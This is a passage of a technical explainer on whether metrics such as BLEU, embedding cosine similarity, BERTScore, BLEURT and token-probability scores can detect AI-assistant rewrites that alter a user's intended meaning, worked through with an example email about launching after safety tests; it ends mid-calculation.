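# Can automatic metrics detect when a rewrite changes what the user meant?

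## What a rewrite should keep, and what a metric can see

Meaning-preservation metrics compare two texts and score how much of the first text's meaning survives in the second. Researchers in natural language processing use them to judge machine translation, summaries, paraphrases and style transfer, the task of changing how a text sounds while keeping its content. People also ask AI assistants to polish emails, reviews and reports, and the rewrite may claim something the writer never meant to claim. A metric that detected this could trigger a warning beside the rewrite.

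The source is the text the user wrote, the instruction is what the user asked the assistant to do with it, and the rewrite is the text the assistant returns. The intended meaning is what the user wanted to convey, which the source may express only in part. Most metrics take only the source and the rewrite as input.

Suppose a user writes the following to colleagues and tells an assistant to "make this more formal":

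Source: "I think we should probably launch only after both safety tests are done."

Here are four rewrites an assistant might return:

- A: "My inclination would be to defer the launch until the two safety tests have been completed."
- B: "We should launch only after both safety tests are complete."
- C: "I think we should probably launch only after one safety test is complete."
- D: "I think we should probably launch before both safety tests are complete."

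A replaces nearly every word and keeps the message. The word "defer" could imply that a date was already set, but few users would mind. B drops "I think" and "probably", which makes a tentative recommendation sound firm. C reduces the two tests the writer wanted to one, and D reverses the advice.

### What the writer meant and what the sentence means

Calling A faithful and B altered assumes that the source shows what the user meant, which is usually roughly true. In *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1957) distinguished what a sign means in general from what a speaker or writer means by it on a particular occasion, and pointed out that the two can differ. On his account, a person who means something by an utterance intends, roughly, to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognize that intention.

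The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates this gap with the sentence "He has not been convicted of a crime yet". It reports only that the man has no conviction, but in many contexts the speaker would also be hinting that he is guilty and will soon be convicted. If an assistant formalizes the sentence as "He has no criminal convictions", the rewrite keeps the literal report but loses the hint. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the writer meant the hint, which can't be determined from the sentence alone.

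According to Grice, readers start by presuming normal meaning: "An utterer is held to intend to convey what is normally conveyed". They need a good reason to accept a departure from normal usage. When in doubt, they look to context, which tells them that a man who calls for a pump at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. Sometimes they ask the speaker afterward, but in the hardest cases, Grice thought, the speaker's answer is less a memory of an earlier intention than a new decision about how to take the words. A metric that takes only two texts as input has little to go on beyond the presumption of normal meaning.

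The word "probably" in the source may report real doubt or just be polite. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2005), in *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face*, gave 112 students at Leeds University Business School eight short statements containing either "probably" or "possibly". Some were neutral predictions, such as one about snow in Scotland, and others were criticisms or impositions, such as "You will probably have to drive me to the airport". For each statement, the students rated how well every probability from 10% to 100% fitted what the speaker might have in mind. The median best-fitting value for "probably" was 66% in neutral statements and 85% in criticisms and impositions.

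In *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, Sirota and Juanchich (2015) studied speakers instead of hearers. They told 132 American online workers that a friend faced a 50% chance of bad news, either a car breaking down or shares losing value. The participants picked a phrase from a list to pass this on, then picked their reason for choosing it. About 42% of the reported intentions were tact or self-protection, rather than simply giving the probability. In the investment scenario, 63% of those who only wanted to inform chose "evenly probable", the phrase that matched the facts, compared with 38% of those who wanted to be tactful and 24% of those who wanted to protect themselves. The friends were imaginary and the choice of phrases was limited, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for office email. But a good share of people evidently choose their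 hedges for reasons other than probability.

Asking an eager team to wait is a mild imposition, so the writer may have added "probably" to be polite. In that case, B may be closer to the intended meaning than its wording suggests. But if the writer was really unsure, B makes them sound more certain than they were. Comparing the two texts can't show which reading is right. The sensible default is to follow Grice's presumption that the source has its normal meaning and count B as altered. The user can still reply that the blunter version is fine.

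### Facts, commitments, stance and tone

A rewrite can alter meaning in several ways, and metrics detect some of them better than others. One way is to change the stated facts, such as who did what, when, and to whom. For example, the assistant would have changed a fact if it had written "security audits" instead of "safety tests".

A rewrite can also change a sentence's commitments, meaning how strongly and how widely it claims something. These include certainty, frequency, quantity and scope. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, gives the example of an editor who changes "roughly 1.5 percent water" in a mineral to "exactly 1.5 percent". A true value of 1.49 percent fits the first wording but makes the second false. The edit makes the claim more precise without any new measurement. Kaliutau distinguishes preserving a passage's overall message from preserving its commitments,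 and a rewrite can easily do the first without the second. B and C both change the commitments, though each is still about waiting for safety testing before a launch.

Kaliutau's test for such changes is whether some possible state of affairs would fit the original wording but not the edited one. The tester doesn't have to find out what is actually true. The test works on "exactly" and on B, which rules out the doubt the source left open. Catching C requires the reverse check, which looks for a situation that the source rules out and the rewrite permits. Launching with one test finished and the other still running goes against the source but is acceptable under C. C therefore weakens a condition, which is as much a change as strengthening a claim.

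Stance is the side a text takes on a question, and how firmly it takes it. D changes the source's stance by arguing for going ahead instead of waiting. Tone, or voice, is how the writer comes across, for example as chatty, stiff, warm or curt. A changes the source's tone, as the user asked.

The categories overlap. "I think" is a matter of tone because it is conversational, but it is also a commitment because it limits the claim to the writer's opinion. An assistant asked for formality has some reason to delete it, so B is a less clear-cut test than D.

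### The instruction decides which changes are errors

Style transfer researchers have faced this problem for years. Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021), in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, define the task as learning p(t′ | s, t), the probability of an output text t′ given an input text t and a desired style attribute s. A good output has to show the new attribute, preserve the content and read as if a person wrote it. Preserving the content is a requirement because showing the new attribute is trivial on its own. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2017) observed in *Style Transfer in Text* that a model could score 100% on style by producing only words typical of the target style.

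What a rewrite should keep depends on where style ends and content begins, and researchers draw that line in two ways. Jin et al. (2022), in *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer*, describe a linguistic practice, which counts formality as style and semantics as content, and a data-driven one, which counts whatever differs between two collections of text as style. Under the data-driven practice, sentiment is a style when the two collections are positive and negative reviews. The survey *Text Style Transfer* (2020) acknowledges that changing a review's sentiment arguably changes its semantics. Troiano and colleagues place several such styles "on the fence between content and style".

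Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, proposed a stricter definition of style transfer. The output must be a paraphrase of the input, so changing sentiment is a different task, attribute transfer. They found that even when the target was formality, human raters accepted fewer than 25% of the outputs of two leading systems of the time as paraphrases of their inputs.

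Someone building a flag for unrequested changes doesn't need to settle this argument, because the user's instruction determines which changes are acceptable in each case. Suppose an assistant changes "The soup was bland" in a review to "The soup was delicately flavoured". This is a requested change if the user asked for a more positive review, but if they asked for a more formal one, it falsifies their opinion and the flag should catch it. A metric whose only inputs are the two texts must return the same score in both cases, so any threshold will give the wrong verdict for one of the two users.

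Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) argue in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* that similarity scores in general cannot distinguish a change of style from an error in content, so content preservation scores fall as the style shift grows. One of their test items is a headline about China's president having lunch with Brazil's president, to be made more positive. The good rewrite describes the two "Great Presidents" strengthening important ties over lunch. The bad one replaces Brazil's president with the Brazilian first lady, but it would probably get a higher similarity score because its wording is closer to the original.

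An early fix, which Pauli and colleagues trace to work on sentiment, was to mask words on a list of style words before comparing the texts. This assumes that each word is either style or content, and the overview *Text Style Transfer* (2024) finds the same assumption behind some of the field's tasks. But hedges can be both. If the list for formality includes "I think" and "probably", B scores as a perfect rewrite.

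### What the metrics compute

The oldest metrics count shared words. Researchers borrowed BLEU and METEOR from machine translation, where they compare a system's output with a human translation. Such references are scarce in style transfer, so many researchers compare the rewrite with the source instead. BLEU calculates the share of the rewrite's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the comparison text. It then takes the geometric mean of those four shares and lowers the score if the rewrite is too short. METEOR also counts words as matches if they share a stem or are synonyms.

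With the source as the reference, and ignoring capitals and punctuation, the counts for the four rewrites are these:

| Rewrite | Change in meaning | Words also in the source | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none to speak of | 3 of 16 | 0.00 |
| B | hedge dropped | 9 of 10 | 0.52 |
| C | both tests become one | 9 of 13 | 0.58 |
| D | advice reversed | 10 of 12 | 0.58 |

A, the faithful rewrite, scores lowest. Its zero is partly an artefact, since A shares no run of three words with the source and BLEU uses a geometric mean, which is zero if any component is zero. Smoothed versions of BLEU would raise A's score slightly, but it would stay far below the others. METEOR's stemming would raise C's score by matching "test" with "tests". Krishna and colleagues criticise BLEU for giving no extra weight to the words that matter most; in D, for example, "before" counts for no more than "are". Of the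 23 style-transfer papers they surveyed, 15 relied on measures of this type.

The other families try to get past the wording:

- Embedding metrics turn each text into a list of numbers, built so that similar texts lie close together, and measure how nearly the two lists point the same way.
- Token-probability metrics ask how likely a language model finds the words of one text when it has the other in front of it.
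- Entailment metrics use a model that estimates whether a reader who accepts one text must accept the other. Run in both directions, this becomes a test for equal meaning.
- A judge model is a language model with a prompt that asks whether, or how far, the rewrite kept the meaning.

A judge model can have the instruction in its prompt, and Pauli and colleagues built a token-probability score that also includes the requested style. Plain embedding similarity and plain entailment take neither as input. None of the four methods has access to the intended meaning.

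### Ranking systems and flagging one rewrite

Researchers mostly built these scores to compare systems. They run two systems on a thousand sentences, average the scores and see which system does better. Random errors on single sentences tend to cancel in the average, and a bias against heavy rewording does little harm to the ranking if both systems reword about equally. But when a user has one email, a flag is a yes-or-no verdict on a single rewrite, so nothing offsets a false alarm on A or a miss on D.

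Averages can also hide complete failure. Krishna and colleagues built a deliberately useless system for making text formal or informal. It copied its input unchanged 40% of the time and otherwise returned a random sentence in the target style. The copies scored high on meaning, the random sentences scored high on style, and both were fluent. When the researchers averaged each of the three scores over the test set and then combined the averages, the useless system got 58.9, slightly above two real systems at 58.7 and 58.5. They then multiplied the three scores for each sentence before averaging, so that each output had to do well on all three. The useless system fell to 7.3, while the real ones scored 20.0 and 18.6.

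## Scoring a rewrite by the similarity of embeddings

Embedding metrics don't depend on shared wording, so they should score rewrite A, the faithful rewrite that BLEU ranked last, more accurately than BLEU did. Most problems with embedding metrics come from reducing a whole text to a single direction in embedding space.

### From two texts to one number

A neural network called a sentence encoder computes each text's embedding, which usually has several hundred numbers. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, set out a procedure that many later encoders follow:

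1. The encoder splits the source into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. BERT, a language model from 2018, computes a vector for each token. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "launch" gets different numbers in an email about software and in a story about boats.
3. A pooling step combines the token vectors into one vector for the whole text. Sentence-BERT takes their average by default.
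4. The same network does all this again for the rewrite, without access to the source.
5. A formula compares the two resulting vectors, u and v.

The usual formula is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ². The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

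Encoding the texts separately makes sense for search. Reimers and Gurevych estimated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences would take about 65 hours if BERT had to process every pair together, but about 5 seconds with separate vectors. Checking a rewrite involves only one pair, so it gains almost nothing from the speed. And once each text has become a single vector, no later step can line up "before" in the rewrite with "after" in the source. When Reimers and Gurevych scored the similarity of arguments on a topic missing from the training data, Sentence-BERT fell about 7 points behind a BERT model that processed both arguments together. They attribute the gap to that model's ability to compare the arguments word by word.

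### An invented example with three axes

Suppose an encoder produced just three numbers, one each for topic, style and polarity (whether the text is for or against something). The values below are invented.

| Text | Topic | Style | Polarity | Cosine with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Faithful formal rewrite | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Reversed near-copy | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.82 |

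For the faithful rewrite, the top of the fraction is 9 − 2 + 1 = 8 and the bottom is √11 × √14, or about 12.4. For the reversed copy, the top is 9 + 1 − 1 = 9 and the bottom is √11 × √11 = 11.

The reversed copy scores higher than the faithful rewrite, so any threshold high enough to catch the reversed copy also flags the faithful rewrite. The user asked for a large change of style, and the faithful rewrite has one, but the formula lowers the score for a change of style just as it does for a reversal of meaning. In this example, the change of style lowered the score more than the reversal did.

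Deleting the style column would give the faithful rewrite a score of 1.00 and the reversed copy 0.80. A real encoder has no separate style column to delete, because it mixes style, topic and polarity across hundreds of unlabeled coordinates.

### What encoders learn to count as similar

How much the topic affects the similarity score depends on how the embedding model was trained. Reimers and Gurevych found that averaging BERT's token vectors gave worse similarity scores than averaging older word vectors that ignore context. They therefore trained the network further on about a million sentence pairs labelled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". A small classifier predicted the label from the two sentence embeddings, u and v, and the differences between their coordinates. After training, they dropped the classifier and used the cosine of u and v as the similarity score. But the classifier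 could learn to recognise contradictions from a handful of coordinates, and nothing in the training forced those coordinates to have much effect on the cosine.

Many newer encoders use contrastive training, which works on the similarity score directly. The training data are pairs of sentences that should lie close together, and the encoder processes a batch of N pairs at a time. In the notation of *English Contrastive Learning Can Learn Universal Cross-lingual Sentence Embeddings* (2022), the loss for pair i is:

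Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)) ]

Here hᵢ is the embedding of the sentence, hᵢ⁺ is the embedding of its partner, and the sum runs over all N partners in the batch. The loss is small when a sentence is much closer to its own partner than to the others. In a mixed batch, most of the other partners are about different topics. A sentence about safety tests might share a batch with sentences about football and soup, so the topic alone is enough to identify its partner. Training therefore strongly rewards separating topics, with very little reward for separating "before" from "after".

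*SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) made the task harder by adding contradictions as negative examples. A contradiction usually shares the original sentence's topic, so the encoder has to separate the two by something other than topic. This should help with rewrites like D. But the positive examples were entailment pairs, and entailment can run in only one direction. "Launch only after both tests" entails "launch only after one test", so a pair like the source and C would count as a positive example, and training would move their embeddings closer together.

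Some embedding models are trained to treat sentences on the same topic as similar. In one experiment, Reimers and Gurevych used about 1.8 million triplets from Wikipedia, each with an anchor sentence, a second sentence from the same section and a third from a different section of the same article. They trained the model to place the anchor closer to the second sentence than to the third. In one triplet, the anchor is "Arnold joined the BBC Radio Drama Company in 1988" and the second sentence is "Arnold gained media attention in May 2012". Treating these sentences as similar is reasonable for searching an encyclopedia, but neither would be an acceptable rewrite of the other.

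Political arguments also suggest that embedding similarity doesn't measure agreement. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) compares each of 192,975 replies from two American political forums on Reddit with the comment it answered and with another comment from the same thread. The replies were far closer to the comments they answered. Replies to the other political camp were also slightly closer to their targets than replies within a camp. This is partly because people quote their opponents more often, but the order stayed the same after Liu and Shu removed replies with quotations. Not every reply to an opponent disagrees, but a measure of agreement would be unlikely to score replies to opponents higher than replies to allies.

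### BERTScore and BLEURT

BERTScore keeps the token vectors and skips the pooling. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, match each token xᵢ of the reference, here the source, to the most similar rewrite token yⱼ. The average of these best matches is the recall:

R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Precision, P, does the same in the other direction, starting from each token of the rewrite. The final score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

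Comparing embeddings handles paraphrase better than counting matching words. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". Contextual vectors can match "foreign" with "imported". Recall falls when part of the source has no counterpart in the rewrite, as when B drops "I think" and "probably", and precision falls when the assistant adds something. F1 combines the two, so a flag for changed meaning would work better if it used them separately.

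D remains a problem. "After" and "before" appear in similar surroundings, so their vectors are probably close, and "after" may well have a good match. Even if it had none, recall could fall by at most 1/13, or about 0.08, since the source has thirteen words (counting one token per word). Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that gives rare tokens more influence, but it would probably make matters worse here, because it would raise the weight of "safety" and lower that of "only", "both" and "not", common words that do much to determine what a sentence commits the writer to.

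BLEURT takes the two texts together as input and predicts the rating a person would give. In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) started from BERT and wanted a metric that could learn from human ratings without failing on unfamiliar data. *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022) describes an extra training stage between ordinary BERT training and the final tuning. In that stage, the developers altered Wikipedia sentences by dropping words, by masking words and letting BERT fill the gaps, and by translating sentences into another language and back. The model then learned to predict several properties of each pair of original and altered sentences, including its BLEU score, its BERTScore and whether one sentence entailed the other.

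BLEURT is therefore trained partly on contradiction and omission, which is promising, but also partly on shared wording, which is a drawback here. The ratings it learned from came largely from machine translation, where the task doesn't include changing the style. Pauli and colleagues built a test set of heavy but faithful restylings and lighter rewrites with content errors. On it, BLEURT correlated with human ratings better than the other two metrics did, but still weakly (0.29, against 0.11 for BERTScore and 0.01 for cosine similarity).

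### One changed word in a long text

An average over many tokens can hide a change to one of them. If an assistant deletes "not" from a 300-word email, the pooled vector loses one token out of 300. The neighbouring token vectors also shift a little because they depend on context, but most of the email is unchanged. BERTScore's recall can fall by about 0.003 when one token in a text of that length has no match.

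Luo and Chatziafratis (2026), in *Lend Me Your Eyes*, measured how much detail gets lost this way even in single sentences. They took sentences of about 30 words with one name marked, and trained a simple classifier to predict what type of thing the name referred to from the embedding of the whole sentence. When they shifted the pooling weight towards the marked name, accuracy rose by 3 to 11 points.

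An embedding can also contain details that have little effect on the cosine similarity. In the same study, a classifier could identify which country a news article was about from its embedding with 94 to 96% accuracy. Yet giving more weight to the words that indicated the place made the embeddings group by country much better, which means the information was already there but had too little effect on the grouping.

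Scoring sentence by sentence would reduce the dilution, since a lost "not" would then be one token in perhaps fifteen. But it requires matching each original sentence to its rewrite first, which is hard because assistants often merge, split and reorder sentences.

### What a score of 0.94 means

On a scale that runs from −1 to 1, 0.94 looks like near-identity. Whether it is depends on what unrelated texts score with the same encoder. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured this for nineteen encoders on random pairs from standard test sets, and Liu and Shu did it for three encoders on Reddit comments and on answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The table gives the average cosine for random pairs:

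| Encoder | Test sentences (Parupudi) | Reddit (Liu and Shu) | Stack Exchange (Liu and Shu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.111 | 0.02 |
| BGE-base | 0.316 | 0.520 | 0.48 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | – | – |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | – | 0.924 | 0.93 |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | – | – |

With GPT-2, then, two random sentences usually score above 0.94. Its vectors nearly all point the same way, and Parupudi found 41% of their variance in just one of 768 coordinates. Unlike GPT-2 and DeBERTa, the first three encoders in the table were trained for sentence similarity. When random pairs score high, the raw score is misleading, but the encoder can still be useful, as E5-large can rank pairs well within its narrow range of scores.

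The average similarity between unrelated texts also depends on their length. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and compared different comments with each other. Under DeBERTa, the average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150 words, so a score of 0.94 is above average for two unrelated ten-word comments but below average for two unrelated 150-word ones. Training a model for similarity doesn't always prevent this. Under BGE, which was trained that way, the average rose from 0.452 to 0.612, though under all-mpnet-base it barely changed. A common fix is to subtract the average vector of the whole collection from every embedding. Length still had a strong effect after Liu and Shu did this for DeBERTa, with an average similarity of 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150.

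BERTScore values also fall in a narrow band, so Zhang and colleagues proposed rescaling them. They averaged the score over a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline b, then replaced each score R with (R − b) / (1 − b). An unrelated pair now scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but, as they point out, doesn't change their order.

Embedding similarity has trouble ranking rewrites by how well they preserve meaning. In *Style-transfer and Paraphrase*, Yamshchikov, Shibaev and colleagues (2020) had more than 300 English speakers rate the similarity in meaning of 14,000 sentence pairs from 1 to 5. Restaurant reviews rewritten with the opposite sentiment averaged 2.68, and sentences rewritten between informal and formal English averaged 3.83, but the average BERTScore was 0.92 for both. Unrelated reviews scored 0.85 and unrelated sentences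 from the formality data 0.83. Rescaling each group so that unrelated pairs score 0 and identical ones score 1 gives 0.47 for the reviews and 0.53 for the formality rewrites, still a much smaller difference than people saw.

To interpret a similarity score of 0.94, a developer needs scores from the same encoder for two other sets of pairs, similar in length and kind to the real ones. The first set pairs unrelated texts, to show how low scores go in practice. The second pairs originals with rewrites whose meaning someone has deliberately changed, to show whether these score lower than faithful rewrites, which they may not.

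Replacing cosine with another formula won't create that space. Parupudi tried eighteen alternatives. On encoders whose vectors were crowded into a few directions, the best alternative improved the rank correlation with the correct labels by 0.055 on average, but on encoders whose vectors were well spread, the gain was 0.001. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), however, reports consistent improvements over cosine on similarity benchmarks with recos, a measure that gives a perfect score when the coordinates of two vectors rank in the same order. But recos also uses only the two vectors, and neither contains what the user asked for.

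### Two encoders, two verdicts

Wang and Spitz (2024), in *Quantifying the Risks of Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity*, put 819 English paragraphs through four writing assistants and four language models. The paragraphs came from eight kinds of text, including novels, news, manuals and speeches. Wang and Spitz then measured the cosine between each original and its rephrased version with two encoders, Sentence-BERT and ALBERT, a lighter relative of BERT. These are the averages:

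| Tool | Sentence-BERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Grammarly | 0.987 | 0.995 |
| Wordtune | 0.954 | 0.992 |
| Quillbot | 0.938 | 0.988 |
| Vicuna | 0.928 | 0.982 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.926 | 0.980 |
| GPT-4 | 0.924 | 0.978 |
| Rephrase | 0.892 | 0.964 |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.748 | 0.965 |

The encoders rank the first six tools in the same order but disagree about FLAN-T5, which scores by far the lowest under Sentence-BERT and about the same as Rephrase under ALBERT. With a threshold of 0.90, FLAN-T5's average rewrite would be flagged under Sentence-BERT and pass easily under ALBERT. ALBERT is a general language model, so much of the difference is probably due to a high floor like DeBERTa's. FLAN-T5 also cut the texts by a quarter on average, which is some reason to trust the Sentence-BERT score, but we can't tell from the similarity scores alone whether the missing quarter mattered.

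Liu and Shu recommend reporting results from several encoders. When similarity is used to flag rewrites, this is an easy way to find scores that depend on the choice of model. But agreement between encoders is weaker evidence than it may seem, because encoders trained on similar pairs are likely to favor matching topics in the same way, and can all give D a high score.

### Catching a rewrite that has left the subject

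The extra weight on topic helps detect output about the wrong thing, such as when the assistant mixes up two documents, answers an email instead of polishing it, or gives general advice. In the invented example, a text with the source's style and polarity but none of its topic, (0, 1, 1), would score 0.43, well below both rewrites.

Real scores show this gap too. In the data of Yamshchikov and colleagues, BERTScore averaged 0.89 to 0.93 across sets of paraphrases and rewrites, and 0.82 to 0.85 for unrelated pairs. Fu and colleagues measured content preservation with an early form of embedding similarity. Random pairs of titles scored 0.609, while their style transfer systems scored 0.83 or higher. Random pairs of product reviews scored 0.863, which leaves much less room for rewrites to score higher, presumably because reviews resemble one another.

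An encoder with a low floor can therefore serve as a first check that takes little compute. A score near the floor is good evidence that the rewrite has gone badly wrong. A high score shows that the rewrite is still on the same topic, but an answer that stays close to the email's subject could also score high.

### Telling the encoder what to compare

Deleting the style column fixed the invented example, and some recent encoders allow something similar. They take a question or instruction along with the text, and the vector they produce depends on which aspect of the text it is about. Luo and Chatziafratis give the example of a confused customer who asks how a company sets its exchange rates. This message belongs with other confused messages if the encoder is given a question about how customers feel, but with other questions about exchange rates if it is given one about what they need.

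Their test used sets of three messages, where the first had the same emotion as one of the others and the same intent as the other. Each encoder was scored on whether it placed the first message closer to the one that matched a question about emotion or intent. A score of 100 means the question had no effect, and 200 means the closer message always matched it. Ordinary encoders scored about 100, even with the question added to their input. Qwen3-Embedding, which was trained with instructions, scored 190.

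A flag could compare every pair on a few fixed questions, such as what the writer recommends and how sure the writer is. The first should separate D from the source, and the second should separate B from it. This may not work, though, because the tests covered aspects such as topic, country, emotion and intent, and a writer's certainty is subtler. Luo and Chatziafratis also developed a method that uses a language model to choose which words the encoder should weight for a given question. For four of five encoders, the improvement in grouping articles by country was two to six times larger when the article named the country than when it only implied it. Implied stances may be hard to isolate for the same reason.

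Instructions that change from one sentence pair to the next are harder still for encoders. On a test where every pair came with its own instruction, Qwen3-Embedding's scores had no useful correlation with the right answers. Luo and Chatziafratis suspect that training with one instruction per task teaches an encoder to shift all its vectors together, without picking out the words that a particular instruction concerns. Their own method raised the correlations of ordinary encoders from zero to between 0.07 and 0.20, which is still far from dependable. Users ask an assistant for many kinds of changes, so a flag that passed each user's request to the encoder would face this harder task.

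A general language model can produce such vectors without the encoder. *Out-of-the-Box Conditional Text Embeddings from Large Language Models* (2025) prompts a model to express a text in one word with respect to a chosen aspect, then uses the model's internal state as the embedding, with no extra training. Luo and Chatziafratis consider embeddings taken from language models in this general way to be much worse than those from trained encoders.

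Good results on standard tests may also be misleading. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) found that eight encoders did worse on search tasks when the candidates included distractors similar in meaning to the query. A near-copy that reverses the user's meaning is about as similar a distractor as one could construct. Further training with carefully chosen negative examples reduced the problem substantially, so an encoder trained on rewrites that change the meaning might do better than the general-purpose ones.

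The wording of the instruction also affects the scores. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) ran six encoders on eleven datasets with about forty sensible instructions for each. The standard deviation of the scores was typically 2 to 6% of the mean, but it was 30 to 45% for some combinations of encoder and task. They could rank any of the six encoders first by choosing the best instructions for it and the worst for the others. A developer who changes the instruction, even slightly, should measure the floor and the altered pairs again before relying on the old threshold.

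## Scoring a rewrite by token probabilities

A language model can score an existing rewrite by assigning a probability to each of its tokens, without generating any text. Unlike a sentence encoder, it can process the source and the rewrite together, with the user's instruction first, so the same rewrite can get different scores under different instructions.

### From the next token to a score

A language model reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score a rewrite, a developer gives the model the source, feeds in the rewrite one token at a time and records the probability the model had assigned to each one. Suppose the source is the launch email and the rewrite so far is "I think we should probably launch". The next word in the source is "only", so a model might give "only" a probability of 0.85 and "before", the next word in rewrite D,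 a probability of 0.01.

The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole rewrite y given the source x. It shrinks with length however good the rewrite is: forty tokens at 0.9 each come to about 0.015. Most metrics therefore take the logarithm of each probability and average over the n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x)

The highest possible score is 0, which means every token in the rewrite had a probability of 1. With natural logarithms, a score of −0.36 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.7. The idea is that a word that contradicts the source is harder to predict from it than most words in a faithful rewrite.

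Scoring a rewrite without reference to the source measures how ordinary the text is. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log probability. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains a perplexity of k as the uncertainty of choosing among k equally likely options, and treats low perplexity as a sign of conventional writing. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* that text can have low perplexity without making sense. They strung together random picks from the ten most frequent four-token sequences in a Wikipedia collection, and GPT-2 gave the result a perplexity of 4.5, against 25.6 for real paragraphs. Similar strings didn't score well on the metrics they tried for translations and summaries, probably because the nonsense was unrelated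 to the text it was supposed to match.

### Prism and BARTScore

Prism (Thompson and Post, 2020) scores a translation by its probability under a multilingual translation model. The model can take a human reference as input and score the translation as a paraphrase of it. A variant called Prism-src uses the source text as input instead, so it needs no reference.

In *BARTScore*, Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021) replaced Prism's purpose-built model with BART, an existing model that takes one text as input and produces another. They objected that requiring equal meaning, as Prism does, doesn't suit summaries, which leave things out on purpose. But equal meaning is closer to what a user wants when checking a rewrite. One version of BARTScore has extra training on 30,000 paraphrase pairs, which moves it back toward measuring equal meaning.

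Their formula sums log probabilities with equal weights, which *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes as the average above. The score can be computed in either direction. The probability of the output given the source is meant to measure faithfulness, and the probability of a human reference given the output is meant to measure whether the output covers what it should.

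Scoring a rewrite by its probability given the source can miss omissions. Rewrite B drops "I think" and "probably", but missing words have no probabilities to lower its score. At most, the words around the gap become a little less likely. Similarly, when He et al. cut more and more off the ends of texts, the source-to-output version of BARTScore didn't fall steadily. A developer could add the reverse score, the probability of the source given the rewrite. "Probably" would then lower B's score, because nothing in B suggests it. But the reverse score would also be low for A, since most models would assign a low probability to the user's casual wording given A's stiff version.

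### Three instructions for every token

Neither score includes what the user asked for. Pauli and colleagues add it by scoring every token of the rewrite three times, each time with the same source X but a different instruction:

- "Rewrite the following sentence to be S", where S is the requested style
- "Paraphrase the following sentence"
- "Repeat the following sentence"

Call the three probabilities of the i-th token pᵢ(style), pᵢ(paraphrase) and pᵢ(repeat). Each depends on the source, the instruction and the rewrite's earlier tokens. The content preservation score C keeps the highest of the three for each token and averages the logs:

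C = (1/n) Σᵢ log max[ pᵢ(style), pᵢ(paraphrase), pᵢ(repeat) ]

A real rewrite copies some phrases, rewords others and restyles the rest, so no single instruction fits all of it. Because the maximum applies to each token separately, a token lowers the score only if it is unlikely under all three. Here is how that could work for three words from the launch rewrites when the user asks for formality, with invented probabilities:

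| Word in the rewrite | Style | Paraphrase | Repeat | Log of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "completed" in A, for "done" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.01 | −0.92 |
| "safety" in A | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| "one" in C, for "both" | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.001 | −3.91 |

"Completed" gets its credit from the request for formality and "safety" from plain copying. No instruction makes "one" likely.

The method also gives the two users with the soup review different scores, because "delicately flavoured" is a likely replacement for "bland" under an instruction to be more positive and an unlikely one under an instruction to be more formal. In practice, though, the method did worst on sentiment. Pauli and colleagues had only 50 sentiment items in their test set, and on these they found no correlation with human ratings distinguishable from zero, with either of the small Llama models they used (3 and 8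 billion parameters). On the full set, the method ranked above the similarity metrics and below a much larger judge model. In *Mind the Style Gap* (2025), the published version of the study, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent report that it also agreed with people better than a prompted model of similar size did.

Taking a maximum can only raise a token's score, so allowing for style changes this way also lets errors through. How much gets through depends on the wording the model has learned to associate with formality. If formal writing in its training data rarely opens with "I think", "We" is a likely first word under the style instruction, and B's missing hedge counts as part of the requested change.

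### One altered word among forty

All these scores are averages, so they have a dilution problem similar to that of pooled embeddings. In one invented rewrite of 40 tokens, 39 have a probability of 0.9 and one, which reverses the meaning, has 0.05. In another of the same length, which is faithful but worded more freely, every token has a probability of 0.7.

- Altered: (39 × log 0.9 + log 0.05) / 40 = (−4.11 − 3.00) / 40 ≈ −0.18
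- Faithful: log 0.7 ≈ −0.36

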